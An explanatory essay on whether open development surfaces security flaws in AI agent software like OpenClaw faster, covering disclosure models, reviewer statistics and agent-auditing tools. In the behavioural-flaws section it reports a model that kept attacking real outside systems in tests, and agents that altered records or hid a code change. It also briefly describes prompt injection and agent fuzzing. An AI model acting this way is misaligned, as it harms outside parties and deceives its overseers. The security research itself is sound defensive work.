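# Does Open Development Surface Safety Flaws in Agent Software Faster?

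## Agent software, open development and what "faster" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates a computer by running commands, reading and editing files, browsing the web and sending messages from its owner's accounts. The model only takes in and produces text, and software called the agent framework turns its output into actions. One of the most widely used frameworks is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through the messaging apps they already have. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, its repository, the public store of its code and change history, had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

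Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, report a mistake in it or propose a repair. Many programmers believe that software developed this way is safer, because more readers find flaws sooner. This is the many-eyes argument, also known as Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel. Whether it holds for agents depends partly on which parts of the agent are open and the kind of flaw. It also depends on whether "sooner" refers to finding a flaw or to protecting users from it, which can happen months apart.

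### From a message to a shell command

Suppose a user sends their OpenClaw agent a Telegram message asking how much disk space is left on their laptop. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the route such a message takes. The channel adapter for Telegram, one of several that OpenClaw has for different messaging platforms, receives the message and checks the sender against a list of people who may give the agent orders. The adapter then passes the message to the gateway, to which all the other components connect, and the gateway queues it for the agent runtime.

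The runtime now builds a prompt, the full text that the model will see. According to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the prompt includes the framework's base instructions, instructions from any skills (add-ons that extend what the agent can do) and background files. The runtime also includes the earlier conversation and the new message, then sends everything to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the user's own hardware.

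The next steps are much the same in every agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the available tools. Here it would call the shell, the program that accepts typed commands, to run `df -h`, which lists free disk space. The framework runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply to the user, which can take hundreds of rounds.

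The permission check sits between the tool call and the shell. In OpenClaw, the runtime sends the call back through the gateway to a separate process on the user's machine, which compares the command with a policy before running it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documents two main settings. One sets which commands may run: none, only those on an allowlist, or all of them. The other sets when the user has to approve a command: never, only when it is missing from the allowlist, or every time. For commands sent to a paired machine, an approval covers one exact command, and the gateway rejects that command if it or its working directory changes after the user approves it.

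All of this is optional. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's default on the host machine was to allow every command without prompting the user, which the documentation calls "YOLO". With those defaults, `df -h` runs immediately, and so would a command that erased the user's files.

The check is ordinary code that runs after the model has chosen what to do. Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text in the same prompt, so an email or web page can carry planted instructions (prompt injection), and the check treats the resulting command like any other. Mistakes in the code around the model matter just as much. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a local agent runs with the full rights of the user who launched it, and that no barrier inside the runtime contains a fault in one component. The faults it catalogues are familiar from other software,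 such as an unvalidated file path or a permission check that runs too late, but in an agent the faulty code can reach the shell and the user's stored passwords.

### What can be open

"Open" can describe an agent's source code, its development process or its model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Open development here means that anyone can read the source code and its change history, report flaws and propose fixes. The weights may be open or closed.

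OpenClaw can be open in its code, its development and the model it runs on. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the project, keeps the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, and has accepted code changes from thousands of people. The chipmaker Nvidia offers a package, NemoClaw, that installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open Nemotron models. If a user connects OpenClaw to Claude or GPT instead, the code is still open but the model's weights are closed, so the user can inspect the permission check but not the model whose commands it checks.

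Codex has open code but a more restricted development process. OpenAI's *Open source* lists the command-line program as open, but not the code editor extension or the web version. Outsiders may submit bug reports and root-cause analyses, but OpenAI's repository guidelines, *Contributing*, rule out code from outside. Many people can therefore look for flaws in Codex, but only OpenAI can repair them in the official version.

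Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has closed code and closed weights. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves all rights and directs vulnerability reports to HackerOne, a platform where outside security researchers report flaws to companies. So outside researchers examine a closed agent too, but without the published source. That difference is narrower than "open versus closed" suggests.

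The many-eyes argument is about source code, which people can review line by line for a missing check. Published weights let outsiders test a model as thoroughly as they like, but nobody can review billions of numbers that way.

### Code flaws and behavioural flaws

A code flaw is a mistake that someone can locate in the source. Before a new device can control an OpenClaw installation, someone must approve the pairing. In versions before 2026.3.28, the approval command did not pass along the approver's own permission level, so a person who could pair devices but had no administrator rights could approve a device that asked for administrator rights. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the two files that contain the fault. A careful reader could have found it there, and a code change removes it for everyone who updates. It is also a vulnerability, a flaw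 that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do.

A behavioural flaw is a harmful tendency of the running agent that comes from the model or its inputs. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even as it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack.

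A second person reviewing the set-up could have caught the configuration mistake in those tests, but not the model's persistence, because no line of the framework's code produced that behaviour. The same is true of other cases that Anthropic researchers have collected, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change. Zhang and colleagues exclude failures that depend on the model's judgement from their audit because a search of the source tree cannot find them.

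### The life cycle of a vulnerability

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) identifies five events in the life of a vulnerability. A programmer introduces it, someone finds it, it becomes public, a fix is released, and finally every affected machine has the fix. The order can vary. If the finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainers (the people with authority to accept changes and publish releases) can announce it and the fix together, which is called coordinated disclosure. A vendor can also fix a flaw without announcing it, which happens more often with proprietary software.

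Researchers often measure code lifetime, the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it. When several changes are involved, Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first faulty change to the last fix. Code lifetime includes the time taken to discover the flaw and to repair it, but not the time users take to update. The fix delay, from discovery or report to the release of a fix, covers only the repair.

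An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Two agents, one open and one closed, develop the same flaw on 1 March: a missing permission check. A volunteer reading the open agent's code notices it on 4 March and reports it privately. The maintainers have a long queue of reports and release a fix with a public notice on 20 April. Users have to install the fix themselves, and the last one does on 1 October. In the closed agent, a hired tester finds the flaw on 30 April. The company releases a fix on 6 May and installs it on every machine by 10 May.

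| Interval | Open agent | Closed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced to found | 3 days | 60 days |
| Found to fixed | 47 days | 6 days |
| Fixed to last machine updated | 164 days | 4 days |
| Code lifetime (introduced to fixed) | 50 days | 66 days |
| Whole period of exposure | 214 days | 70 days |

The open agent's flaw is discovered twenty times faster, and its code lifetime is also shorter. But the open agent's slowest user is exposed three times as long. The last 164 days of that exposure are also riskier than the earlier ones, because from 20 April anyone, including attackers, can read the notice and compare the old code with the new.

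The numbers in this example were chosen to favor the closed agent. If the open agent also updated itself within four days, its total would fall to 54 days, which is shorter than the closed agent's. The length of an interval also doesn't determine how much harm occurs in it. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that once somebody has found a flaw, the risk depends on what that person intends. A criminal who found the closed agent's flaw in March would have had two months to exploit it before the hired tester noticed it.

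### Advisories, CVE entries and severity scores

Much of the public evidence on these dates comes from advisories, which are published notices that name a vulnerability, the affected versions and usually the fix. A CVE is an entry in the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2026-33579 for the pairing flaw. GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code, also runs an advisory database whose identifiers begin with GHSA. GitHub's staff check some entries for validity. Others arrive unreviewed from the National Vulnerability Database, in which the US standards institute NIST adds detail to CVE entries.

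Most advisories carry a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage would follow. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, up to 6.9 as medium, up to 8.9 as high, and from 9.0 as critical. These scores are less exact than they look. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) shows the pairing flaw at 8.6, or high, on the day of its publication. OSV lists it at 9.4, or critical, under the same version of CVSS. The two ratings differ mainly on whether the damage would spread to systems beyond OpenClaw. Under an older version, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33579* gives 9.9.

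NIST used to add its own score to every CVE. In April 2026 it stopped doing so routinely and began analysing only the entries it considers most important, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). More of the scores now depend on the judgement of the organisation that registered the flaw.

The number of advisories for a product is an unreliable measure of danger, partly because advisories don't correspond one-to-one with flaws. The pairing flaw produced two advisories, one of which was later withdrawn as a duplicate (GitLab, 2026). A very similar missing check, in the code that pairs another kind of device, has its own CVE number (GitLab, *CVE-2026-33577*, 2026). A single CVE can also cover several flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a Linux CVE for missing checks in several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers, flaws that five separate changes introduced over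 eight years.

Advisory counts also depend on how hard people search. Suwansathit and colleagues found that a coordinated audit accounted for OpenClaw's first 73 advisories, up to 16 February 2026, and that another 150 followed in the next twelve days. The software had become famous and far more people were looking for flaws, but it had hardly become three times as dangerous in that time. A closed product whose maker repairs flaws silently may have no advisories at all, however many flaws it has.

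A count of advisories also excludes risks from software that works as designed. By mid-April 2026, 77 of OpenClaw's advisories concerned the policy check between a tool call and the shell. On a machine that allows every command without asking, an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to bypass that check. This permissive default may well expose users to more risk than any of the 77 flaws, but it is a documented setting, so the count excludes it.

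## Arguments and models for and against many eyes

The best-known statement of the many-eyes argument is Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on how volunteers built Linux. Raymond had believed that software as large as an operating system needed a small group of experts who worked in isolation and released nothing until it was ready. He called this the cathedral. Linus Torvalds ran Linux more like a bazaar, releasing new versions early and often, delegating whatever he could and taking contributions from almost anyone. Raymond then ran his own project, the email program fetchmail, the same way and judged it a success.

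Eric Raymond argues in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* that frequent releases put as many person-hours as possible into finding bugs. With enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He summarizes this as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Access to the source helps testers point to a suspicious line instead of only describing a crash. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

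Raymond was writing about bugs in general, most of which eventually cause failures that users see. A security flaw may never cause one. With the OpenClaw pairing flaw described earlier, legitimate approvals still worked, so ordinary users had no reason to suspect that a check was missing. For flaws like this, Raymond's argument depends on people reading the code to look for ways to attack it.

### Whether anyone reads the code

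Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws, asked, "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" (quoted in Schryen, 2011, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*). Levy's essay *Wide Open Source*, excerpted by Linux Today, points out that attackers had found many of the holes in open-source software first. Defenders sometimes learned of a hole only when they discovered an attacker's tools on a compromised machine. Levy also cited the Gauntlet firewall, whose maker gave customers the source code and received almost no bug reports in return.

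Perens replied in *Open Source Critique Criticized* that Gauntlet was never open source. Its maker kept the exclusive right to sell it, so a customer who fixed it would have been working for the maker for free. This weakens Levy's example, but it also implies that publishing code isn't enough, because readers need a reason to study it.

John Viega's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, published in Datamation, describes security holes in code he wrote for Mailman, an open-source program for running mailing lists. For three years, the holes let an attacker into the computer running it. Anyone with a little security knowledge and a text-search tool could have found them in seconds. People installed Mailman thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes until Viega learned more about security and noticed them himself. He suspects that every user assumed somebody else had checked. Programmers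 usually open the source to change a feature, read only the part they need and don't think about security while they do it.

Serious flaws survived for years in the file-transfer server wu-ftpd, even though it had fewer than 8,000 lines of code and hackers and auditors examined them many times. In one case an automated tool flagged a real flaw, and researchers spent a couple of days on it before wrongly concluding that nobody could exploit it. Viega therefore objects both that people may not look at the code and that those who do may not recognise a difficult flaw. He still thought that publishing source code helped defenders more than attackers.

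David Wheeler's *Open Source Security* describes a case that supports Raymond. Between 1992 and 1994, the software company Borland put a back door, a secret means of access, into its InterBase database. It stayed there for at least six years while the code was closed. Borland published the source in July 2000, and volunteers working on the code found the back door that December. Wheeler notes that anyone could have found it earlier by listing the readable text in the program file, and that attackers may have done so. He thinks openness improves security only if people actually review the code, some of them know what to look for, and fixes reach users quickly.

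### The reviewer formula

Viega's two objections correspond to the two numbers in the simplest model of code review. Suppose *n* people review a piece of code, and each has probability *p* of noticing a particular flaw. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

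With 50 reviewers and *p* = 5%, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 92%. If the flaw is subtle and *p* is 0.1%, the chance falls to 5%, and getting back to 92% would take about 2,600 reviewers. A single expert with a 50% chance is more likely to find the flaw than 50 people with a 1% chance each, who together have a 39% chance.

The *n* in the formula is the number of people who review the relevant code for security. Mailman had thousands of users, but its *n* was close to zero. OpenClaw's star count is just as poor a guide to how many people have read its device-pairing code.

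The weakest assumption is that reviewers find flaws independently of one another. According to Viega, many programmers know a handful of functions that cause one common kind of flaw but can't recognise misused encryption. Suppose that none of the 50 reviewers can see half of all flaws, and that each has a 10% chance of noticing any given flaw in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 5% of all flaws on average, but the group now finds about 50% instead of 92%. Another 5,000 reviewers with the same training would add almost nothing, while one specialist who catches half of the hidden flaws would raise the total to about 75%.

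### Anderson's symmetry result

The reviewer formula leaves out attackers, who can also read open code. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, included them in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* and concluded that, under certain assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. He first presented the result in 2002.

He borrowed the mathematics from the study of software reliability. Each flaw has a rate *E*, the chance that an hour of random testing will reveal it. After *t* hours of testing, the probability that the flaw remains is e^(−*Et*). Its expected contribution to the program's failure rate is therefore *E* × e^(−*Et*), and the overall failure rate is the sum of these contributions.

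Flaws that are easy to trigger disappear early, and extremely obscure ones hardly ever cause a failure. At any moment, most failures come from flaws in between, with rates near 1/*t*. Anderson argues that in a large, well-tested program, the number of flaws with a rate near *E* is roughly proportional to 1/*E*, so each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number. If *K* is the constant of proportionality, the sum becomes the integral of *E* × (*K*/*E*) × e^(−*Et*), which equals *K*/*t*, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate. A lower *K* means the code was better to begin with.

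Suppose that every flaw is λ times harder to find without the source. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If both sides have the source and defenders test for *t* hours, attackers then find flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*. If only the defenders have the source, the rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*), so secrecy helps. If neither side has it, the rate is *K*/*t* again. The defenders' *t* hours of testing find only as much as *t*/λ hours with the source would, which leaves λ times as much for attackers to find, but the attackers are also λ times slower at finding it.

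Although a company's own staff have the source, Anderson argues that outside users of a large product do far more testing than they do. If staff test for *a* hours with the source and outsiders for *b* hours without it, his model gives attackers a rate of *K*/(λ*a* + *b*). If 30 employees test for six months and λ is as high as 100, their work equals 18,000 months of outside testing, which 30,000 outside testers would match in 18 days.

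The result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and alike, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson lists more than a dozen ways real software departs from these conditions, and he wanted people to argue about those departures.

Several arguments favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they know that others will read their work, and users of open software may be better at reporting problems. Companies often keep quiet about flaws to protect their image, and Anderson had known vendors to release a fix only after television coverage. He also made a rough comparison of Windows and Linux. Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users, so under the model it should have been that much more reliable, yet both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Open code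 might therefore start out better or get more effective testing, but the evidence is thin because such counts are so unreliable.

Other departures favour attackers or closed code. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can quickly search open code for places where it works, while testing a closed program for the same weakness takes longer. Source access also makes it easier to see which code is new, and new code contains most of the bugs. Volunteers tend to neglect dull components, such as smartcard reader drivers, that a hostile government might study intensively. Volunteers may also free-ride on each other's work, whereas a company can assign somebody to the job.

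Having many rare flaws in a program helps attackers whether the code is open or closed, because an attacker needs only one. In Anderson's example, a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one that the attacker has.

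### A race with a fix delay

The assumption that developers fix flaws immediately is especially unrealistic, and a small model shows how much it matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose defenders find a given flaw in a closed agent at an average rate of 0.4 a year and attackers at 0.1 a year, and that a fix takes three months after a defender finds the flaw.

Attackers find the flaw first in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, of cases. In the other 80%, their chance of finding it during the three months before the fix is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.25), or about 2.5%. In total, attackers find the flaw before the fix in about 22% of cases.

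Suppose next that the developer publishes the source code and both sides find flaws five times faster, as in Anderson's symmetrical world, while fixes still take three months. The average time to first discovery falls from two years to under five months. But attackers have a 12% chance of finding the flaw while the developers are working on the fix, and the total share of flaws that attackers find before a fix is ready rises to about 29%.

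| Scenario | Average time to first discovery | Attackers have the flaw before the fix | Average time attackers hold it unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, three-month fix | 24 months | 22% | 6.6 months |
| Both sides five times faster, three-month fix | 4.8 months | 29% | 1.9 months |
| Both sides five times faster, 18-day fix | 4.8 months | 22% | 1.3 months |
| Only defenders five times faster, three-month fix | 5.7 months | 7% | 0.5 months |

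The last column averages over all flaws and counts zero when attackers don't find the flaw in time. By this measure, opening the code helps a great deal. Attackers find more flaws, but they no longer keep one for years before a defender notices it. Which column matters more depends on the attack. A spy who wants to keep reading someone's messages loses a lot when the flaw lasts two months instead of seven. A thief who takes stored passwords from an agent's computer needs only a few minutes, so for that kind of attack the rise from 22% to 29% is a real loss for defenders.

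With an immediate fix, the share would be 20% at either speed, which is Anderson's symmetry. With a delay, developers have to speed up their fixes as much as openness speeds up discovery to keep the share the same. Many-eyes supporters implicitly assume the case in the bottom row, where openness helps defenders much more than attackers. Wheeler gives a reason to expect some shift in that direction. Attackers can find flaws by feeding a program strange inputs or translating its machine code back into something readable, but people who want to repair or improve the program need the source.

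### Whether finding flaws pays at all

The race ends when the fix comes out, but users who haven't installed it are then in more danger. This led Eric Rescorla to ask, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), whether well-meaning researchers should look for flaws at all.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers use the information against everyone who hasn't updated. Call the harm from those attacks *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody finds the flaw again, it does no harm. If attackers find it again, they first exploit it in secret, causing harm *C*priv, and *C*pub still follows when the flaw becomes public. If *p* is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the total harm only if *p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

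This condition is hard to meet. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 80%. Even if they do equal damage, it has to exceed 50%. Rescorla thought the true figure was much lower. If a program contains a huge number of flaws and people find them in random order, two people will rarely find the same one, and removing a few flaws will barely reduce the number left for attackers to find. His data on published vulnerabilities showed at best a slow decline in the rate of discovery, and he could not rule out that there was no decline.

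Rescorla also considered the possibility that attackers eventually rediscover every flaw. Reporting would then prevent some harm, but it would make the public attacks happen sooner, and people generally prefer harm to come later. If harm counts for 3% less with each year of delay, an attacker's discovery would have to be about 12% more harmful than a researcher's for reporting to be worthwhile. At 12% a year, it would have to be 52% more harmful. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, because heavy use of a secret flaw usually reveals it.

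Rescorla named several limits to the argument. The argument covers routine flaws of a known type, not research into new kinds of attack or defence. Faster updating would lower *C*pub and make reporting more worthwhile. Silent fixes could also make finding flaws worthwhile, which gives closed vendors an advantage because an open project's changes are public. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, since Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers compared old and new versions of closed programs to find silent fixes.

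Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, disputed both Rescorla's data and his claim about rediscovery. Rescorla's database had unreliable dates for when flaws appeared and when people found them, omitted many older flaws and did not show how hard people had been searching. With cleaner data on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, Ozment found signs that the stock of flaws was shrinking, though he acknowledged that a model without depletion might fit as well. He also found that separate people had reported the same flaw in nearly 8% of the cases where Microsoft credited an outside finder.

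Ozment thought that finders overlap because they use similar tools, concentrate on the same critical parts of a program, and all look for a new type of flaw once somebody describes it. Thor Lancelot Simon had already told Rescorla on a mailing list that the bugs he himself found were very often ones that other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied, in a thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that rediscovery was an open question that researchers had not studied enough.

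Ozment's figure disproves the idea that rediscovery is negligible, but 8% is still far below 50% or 80%. The gap is narrower than it looks because he could count only the repeat reports that arrived while Microsoft was preparing a fix, which usually took months. If 8% of flaws were rediscovered every three months at a steady rate, the total after five years would be about 81%. On that assumption, reporting makes sense for software that people use for a long time. Rescorla's case for silence is stronger for a version that most users replace within weeks, provided that the next version doesn't contain the same flaw.

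### How cheap AI reviewers change the inputs

A developer can now have a language model read an entire program for security flaws as often as the budget allows. This largely answers Levy's argument, since even an unpopular project can have its code read. Mailman's holes, which a text search would have revealed, are the kind of flaw a model should catch.

Running a model repeatedly makes it easy to increase *n* in the reviewer formula, but fifty runs of one model aren't fifty independent reviewers. If the model can't recognise half of the flaws, the group again can't find more than 50% of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about automation in general, that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems' blind spots are correlated. The next section covers experiments on *p*, but until the overlap between reviewers is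 also known, adding a different model or a human specialist would probably help more than another run of the same model.

AI increases testing on both sides of Anderson's model. It probably lowers λ, because an AI that reads machine code well can search a closed program almost as easily as an open one. But a company can also run thousands of AI reviewers on its private source before release. Anderson could treat staff testing as minor because staff were expensive. If that testing becomes cheap while λ stays well above 1, λ*a could outweigh everything that outsiders contribute, giving closed development an advantage that his original argument ruled out. AI also speeds up the writing of new code, and Anderson expected faster coding to make software less dependable if testing didn't keep pace.

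The race becomes harder for defenders if only discovery speeds up. Suppose both sides find flaws fifty times faster than in the original closed example, while fixes still take three months. First discovery takes about two weeks, and attackers have the flaw before it is fixed in 77% of cases. They hold it for an average of 1.8 months, barely less than the 1.9 months at five times the speed, because almost all of the remaining exposure is the wait for the fix. Cutting that wait to a week lowers the 77% to 27%, though maintainers may not be able to work that quickly. Defenders can also avoid part of the race by running the reviewers on each change before accepting it, since attackers cannot exploit a flaw that never reaches a release.

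For Rescorla's condition, the most important change is that rediscovery becomes more likely. Researchers and attackers who use the same few models are likely to find many of the same flaws, so a researcher who keeps quiet about a flaw has less reason to expect it to stay hidden. This strengthens Ozment's case for finding and fixing flaws. But attackers can also use AI to turn a published fix into a working attack more quickly, which raises *C*pub and makes each report more harmful to users who are slow to update.

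## Experiments on reviewers and visible source code

The reviewer formula depends on *p*, the chance that one reviewer notices a given flaw. Two experiments measured *p* for developers reading short pieces of code, with results from 3% to 65%. Other researchers have tested automated reviewers on agent software. A few experiments are relevant to the argument's second premise, that seeing the source helps.

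### How often a developer notices a flaw

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a code change of about 140 lines, without mentioning security. Most of the reviewers had at least three years of professional experience. The change let a company manage its employees' holidays, but it did not check something that users typed in. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the typed text becomes part of a database command. The other let users benefit from entering a negative number.

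The two mistakes have the same cause and much the same remedy, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The researchers then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. After the warning, another 13 people found the SQL injection and another seven found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 never found the flaw, and some mistook an ordinary bug for it.

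*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers miss flaws because they aren't looking for them. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for signing up to a web service. When the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked the others to look for security problems.

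Only one of the 33 people without instructions noticed the leaking log, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff about this mistake. When the researchers asked others to look for security problems, 46% noticed it. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the code, made no significant difference. One participant who missed the MD5 problem explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Viega suspected that Mailman's users had made the same assumption.

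The last column of this table applies the reviewer formula to these results. It assumes that the reviewers are drawn at random from the same pool as the participants and work separately.

| Flaw | Asked to look for security problems? | Share who found it | Reviewers needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 65% | 3 |
| Unchecked number | No | 21% | 10 |
| Password in log file | No | 3% | 75 |
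| Password in log file | Yes | 46% | 4 |
| MD5 | No | 21% | 10 |
| MD5 | Yes | 61% | 3 |

The figure of 75 is very rough because it depends on one person's success. Still, a one-line request to think about security appears to help as much as adding a great many reviewers.

In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more effective, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Braz and colleagues cite this experiment to support the view that finding a flaw takes several reviewers, which can make manual review too expensive to be practical.

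Evidence from real projects is less consistent. Braz and colleagues cite several studies in which more reviews and more reviewers were associated with better security, but a study of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, contradicted them. Another study found that only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws.

Reviewers probably do worse in ordinary work than in these experiments. The researchers asked participants to review all of a short, self-contained piece of code, and discarded the results of people who didn't take the task seriously. In the 2022 experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the page never finished. OpenClaw has more than 16,000 code files, and nobody has to read any of them. A measured *p* of 21% applies only when a developer is already looking at the right 160 lines.

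### ClawAudit

Automated tools can read all 16,000 files. Zhang and colleagues developed ClawAudit, a set of agent-specific rules for static analysis, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. They measured how many of OpenClaw's known flaws automated tools could find without these rules, and how many more they found with them.

The researchers collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each one, they looked for the change that fixed the flaw and downloaded the affected files as they were just before that change. This gave them usable code for 446 advisories. They used the 229 published before 1 April to write their rules and kept the other 217 for a single test at the end.

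The researchers wrote 47 rules for Semgrep, a tool that compares code with templates. They wrote another 30 for CodeQL, which turns a program into a searchable database and is better at recognising a safeguard in a separate helper function. Many of the rules describe a risky operation without a safeguard. One flags code that builds a file path from a value with a name such as "filename" or "input" if nothing in the same function checks that the path stays inside the permitted folder.

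| Tool | Test flaws found with general rules | Test flaws found after adding ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

These percentages are the tools' recall, the share of known flaws they flag. Recall on the older advisories was within four percentage points of these figures, so the rules did not work only on the examples they were based on.

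Semgrep had about 2,815 general rules, most of them suited to ordinary web applications. Adding ClawAudit, a set of 47 rules from people who had studied agent code, tripled the share of flaws it found. The general rules had missed all 15 flaws in the collection that involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files and can lead an agent out of its permitted folder. With ClawAudit, Semgrep flagged 13 of them.

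The test also shows how much two automated reviewers overlap. With only their general rules, Semgrep and CodeQL together found 68 of the 217 flaws, nine of which both tools found. Two fully independent tools with the same recall would have had six or seven finds in common, so the second tool added almost as much as the reviewer formula predicts. But neither tool found the other 149 flaws, and it took different knowledge, rather than another run of the same rules, to improve on that result.

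Recall was scored leniently, because an alarm anywhere in a file that the fix changed counted as a detection, even if it pointed to an unrelated line. The recall figures also cover only flaws that somebody had already found and published. Some kinds of flaw remained difficult to detect. A list of forbidden commands that lacks one dangerous entry looks just like a complete list, and even with ClawAudit's help the two tools caught only 38% and 50% of such cases.

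Zhang and colleagues then ran the tools on all of OpenClaw as of 5 June 2026. With ClawAudit, Semgrep raised 3,473 alarms and CodeQL raised 3,756. One person checked 25 alarms from each tool and judged three in each sample to be correct, a precision of 12%. An alarm counted as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, even if an attacker could not exploit it. The true precision may be lower, because the researchers spread their samples across the rules, and the rules that raised the most alarms produced no correct ones in the samples. At 12%, a maintainer working through the Semgrep list would reject about 3,000 alarms to find about 400 correct ones.

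Openness helped this work because outsiders could read the code and study hundreds of past mistakes alongside their fixes. A company with closed software could write similar rules from its private records, but it would have to use its own staff. Attackers can also learn from OpenClaw's advisories.

### Testing agents while they run

A tool that reads code can flag a line without showing that an attacker can reach it. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs, can prove that the line is reachable. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing to agents, whose inputs are requests in ordinary language.

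The tool AgentFuzz looks for places where outside text can reach a sensitive operation, such as running code. A language model first writes requests suited to the agent's functions. AgentFuzz scores each request on its meaning and on how close it brings the agent to the sensitive operation. It then rewrites the most promising requests, changing which function they call and the details they pass to it, until one triggers the flaw.

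Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agent applications and found 34 serious, previously unreported vulnerabilities in 14 of them. By the time the work appeared, 23 of the vulnerabilities had received CVE numbers. AgentFuzz was 33 times as precise as the best earlier method. Seven of the affected projects had more than 10,000 GitHub stars, so their popularity had not been enough to expose these flaws.

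*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of 20 open-source agent applications. Of these, 302 appeared only when the agent used several tools in sequence, so a reviewer who checks each tool separately could miss them. The method uses the tools' source code to decide what to test, which is one way openness helps outside researchers. But the study didn't test closed agents for comparison, so the results don't show how many flaws the same effort would have found without the source code.

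### With and without the source

Finifter and Wagner made an early comparison of source code review and outside testing in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*. They used nine versions of one small web application, each written by a different professional team. One person read the source of all nine, while an automated tool attacked the running programs from outside. Together they found 91 flaws. The reader found 71 and the tool found 39, but only 19 were found by both.

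Because this also compares a human expert with a scanner, the apparent clear advantage can't be credited to source access alone. Of the 20 flaws the reader missed, eight were similar to ones he had spotted elsewhere in the same program, so he knew what to look for. Another eight were in ready-made framework code that he hadn't read. Testing from outside caught both kinds because it doesn't depend on a reader's attention or choice of files.

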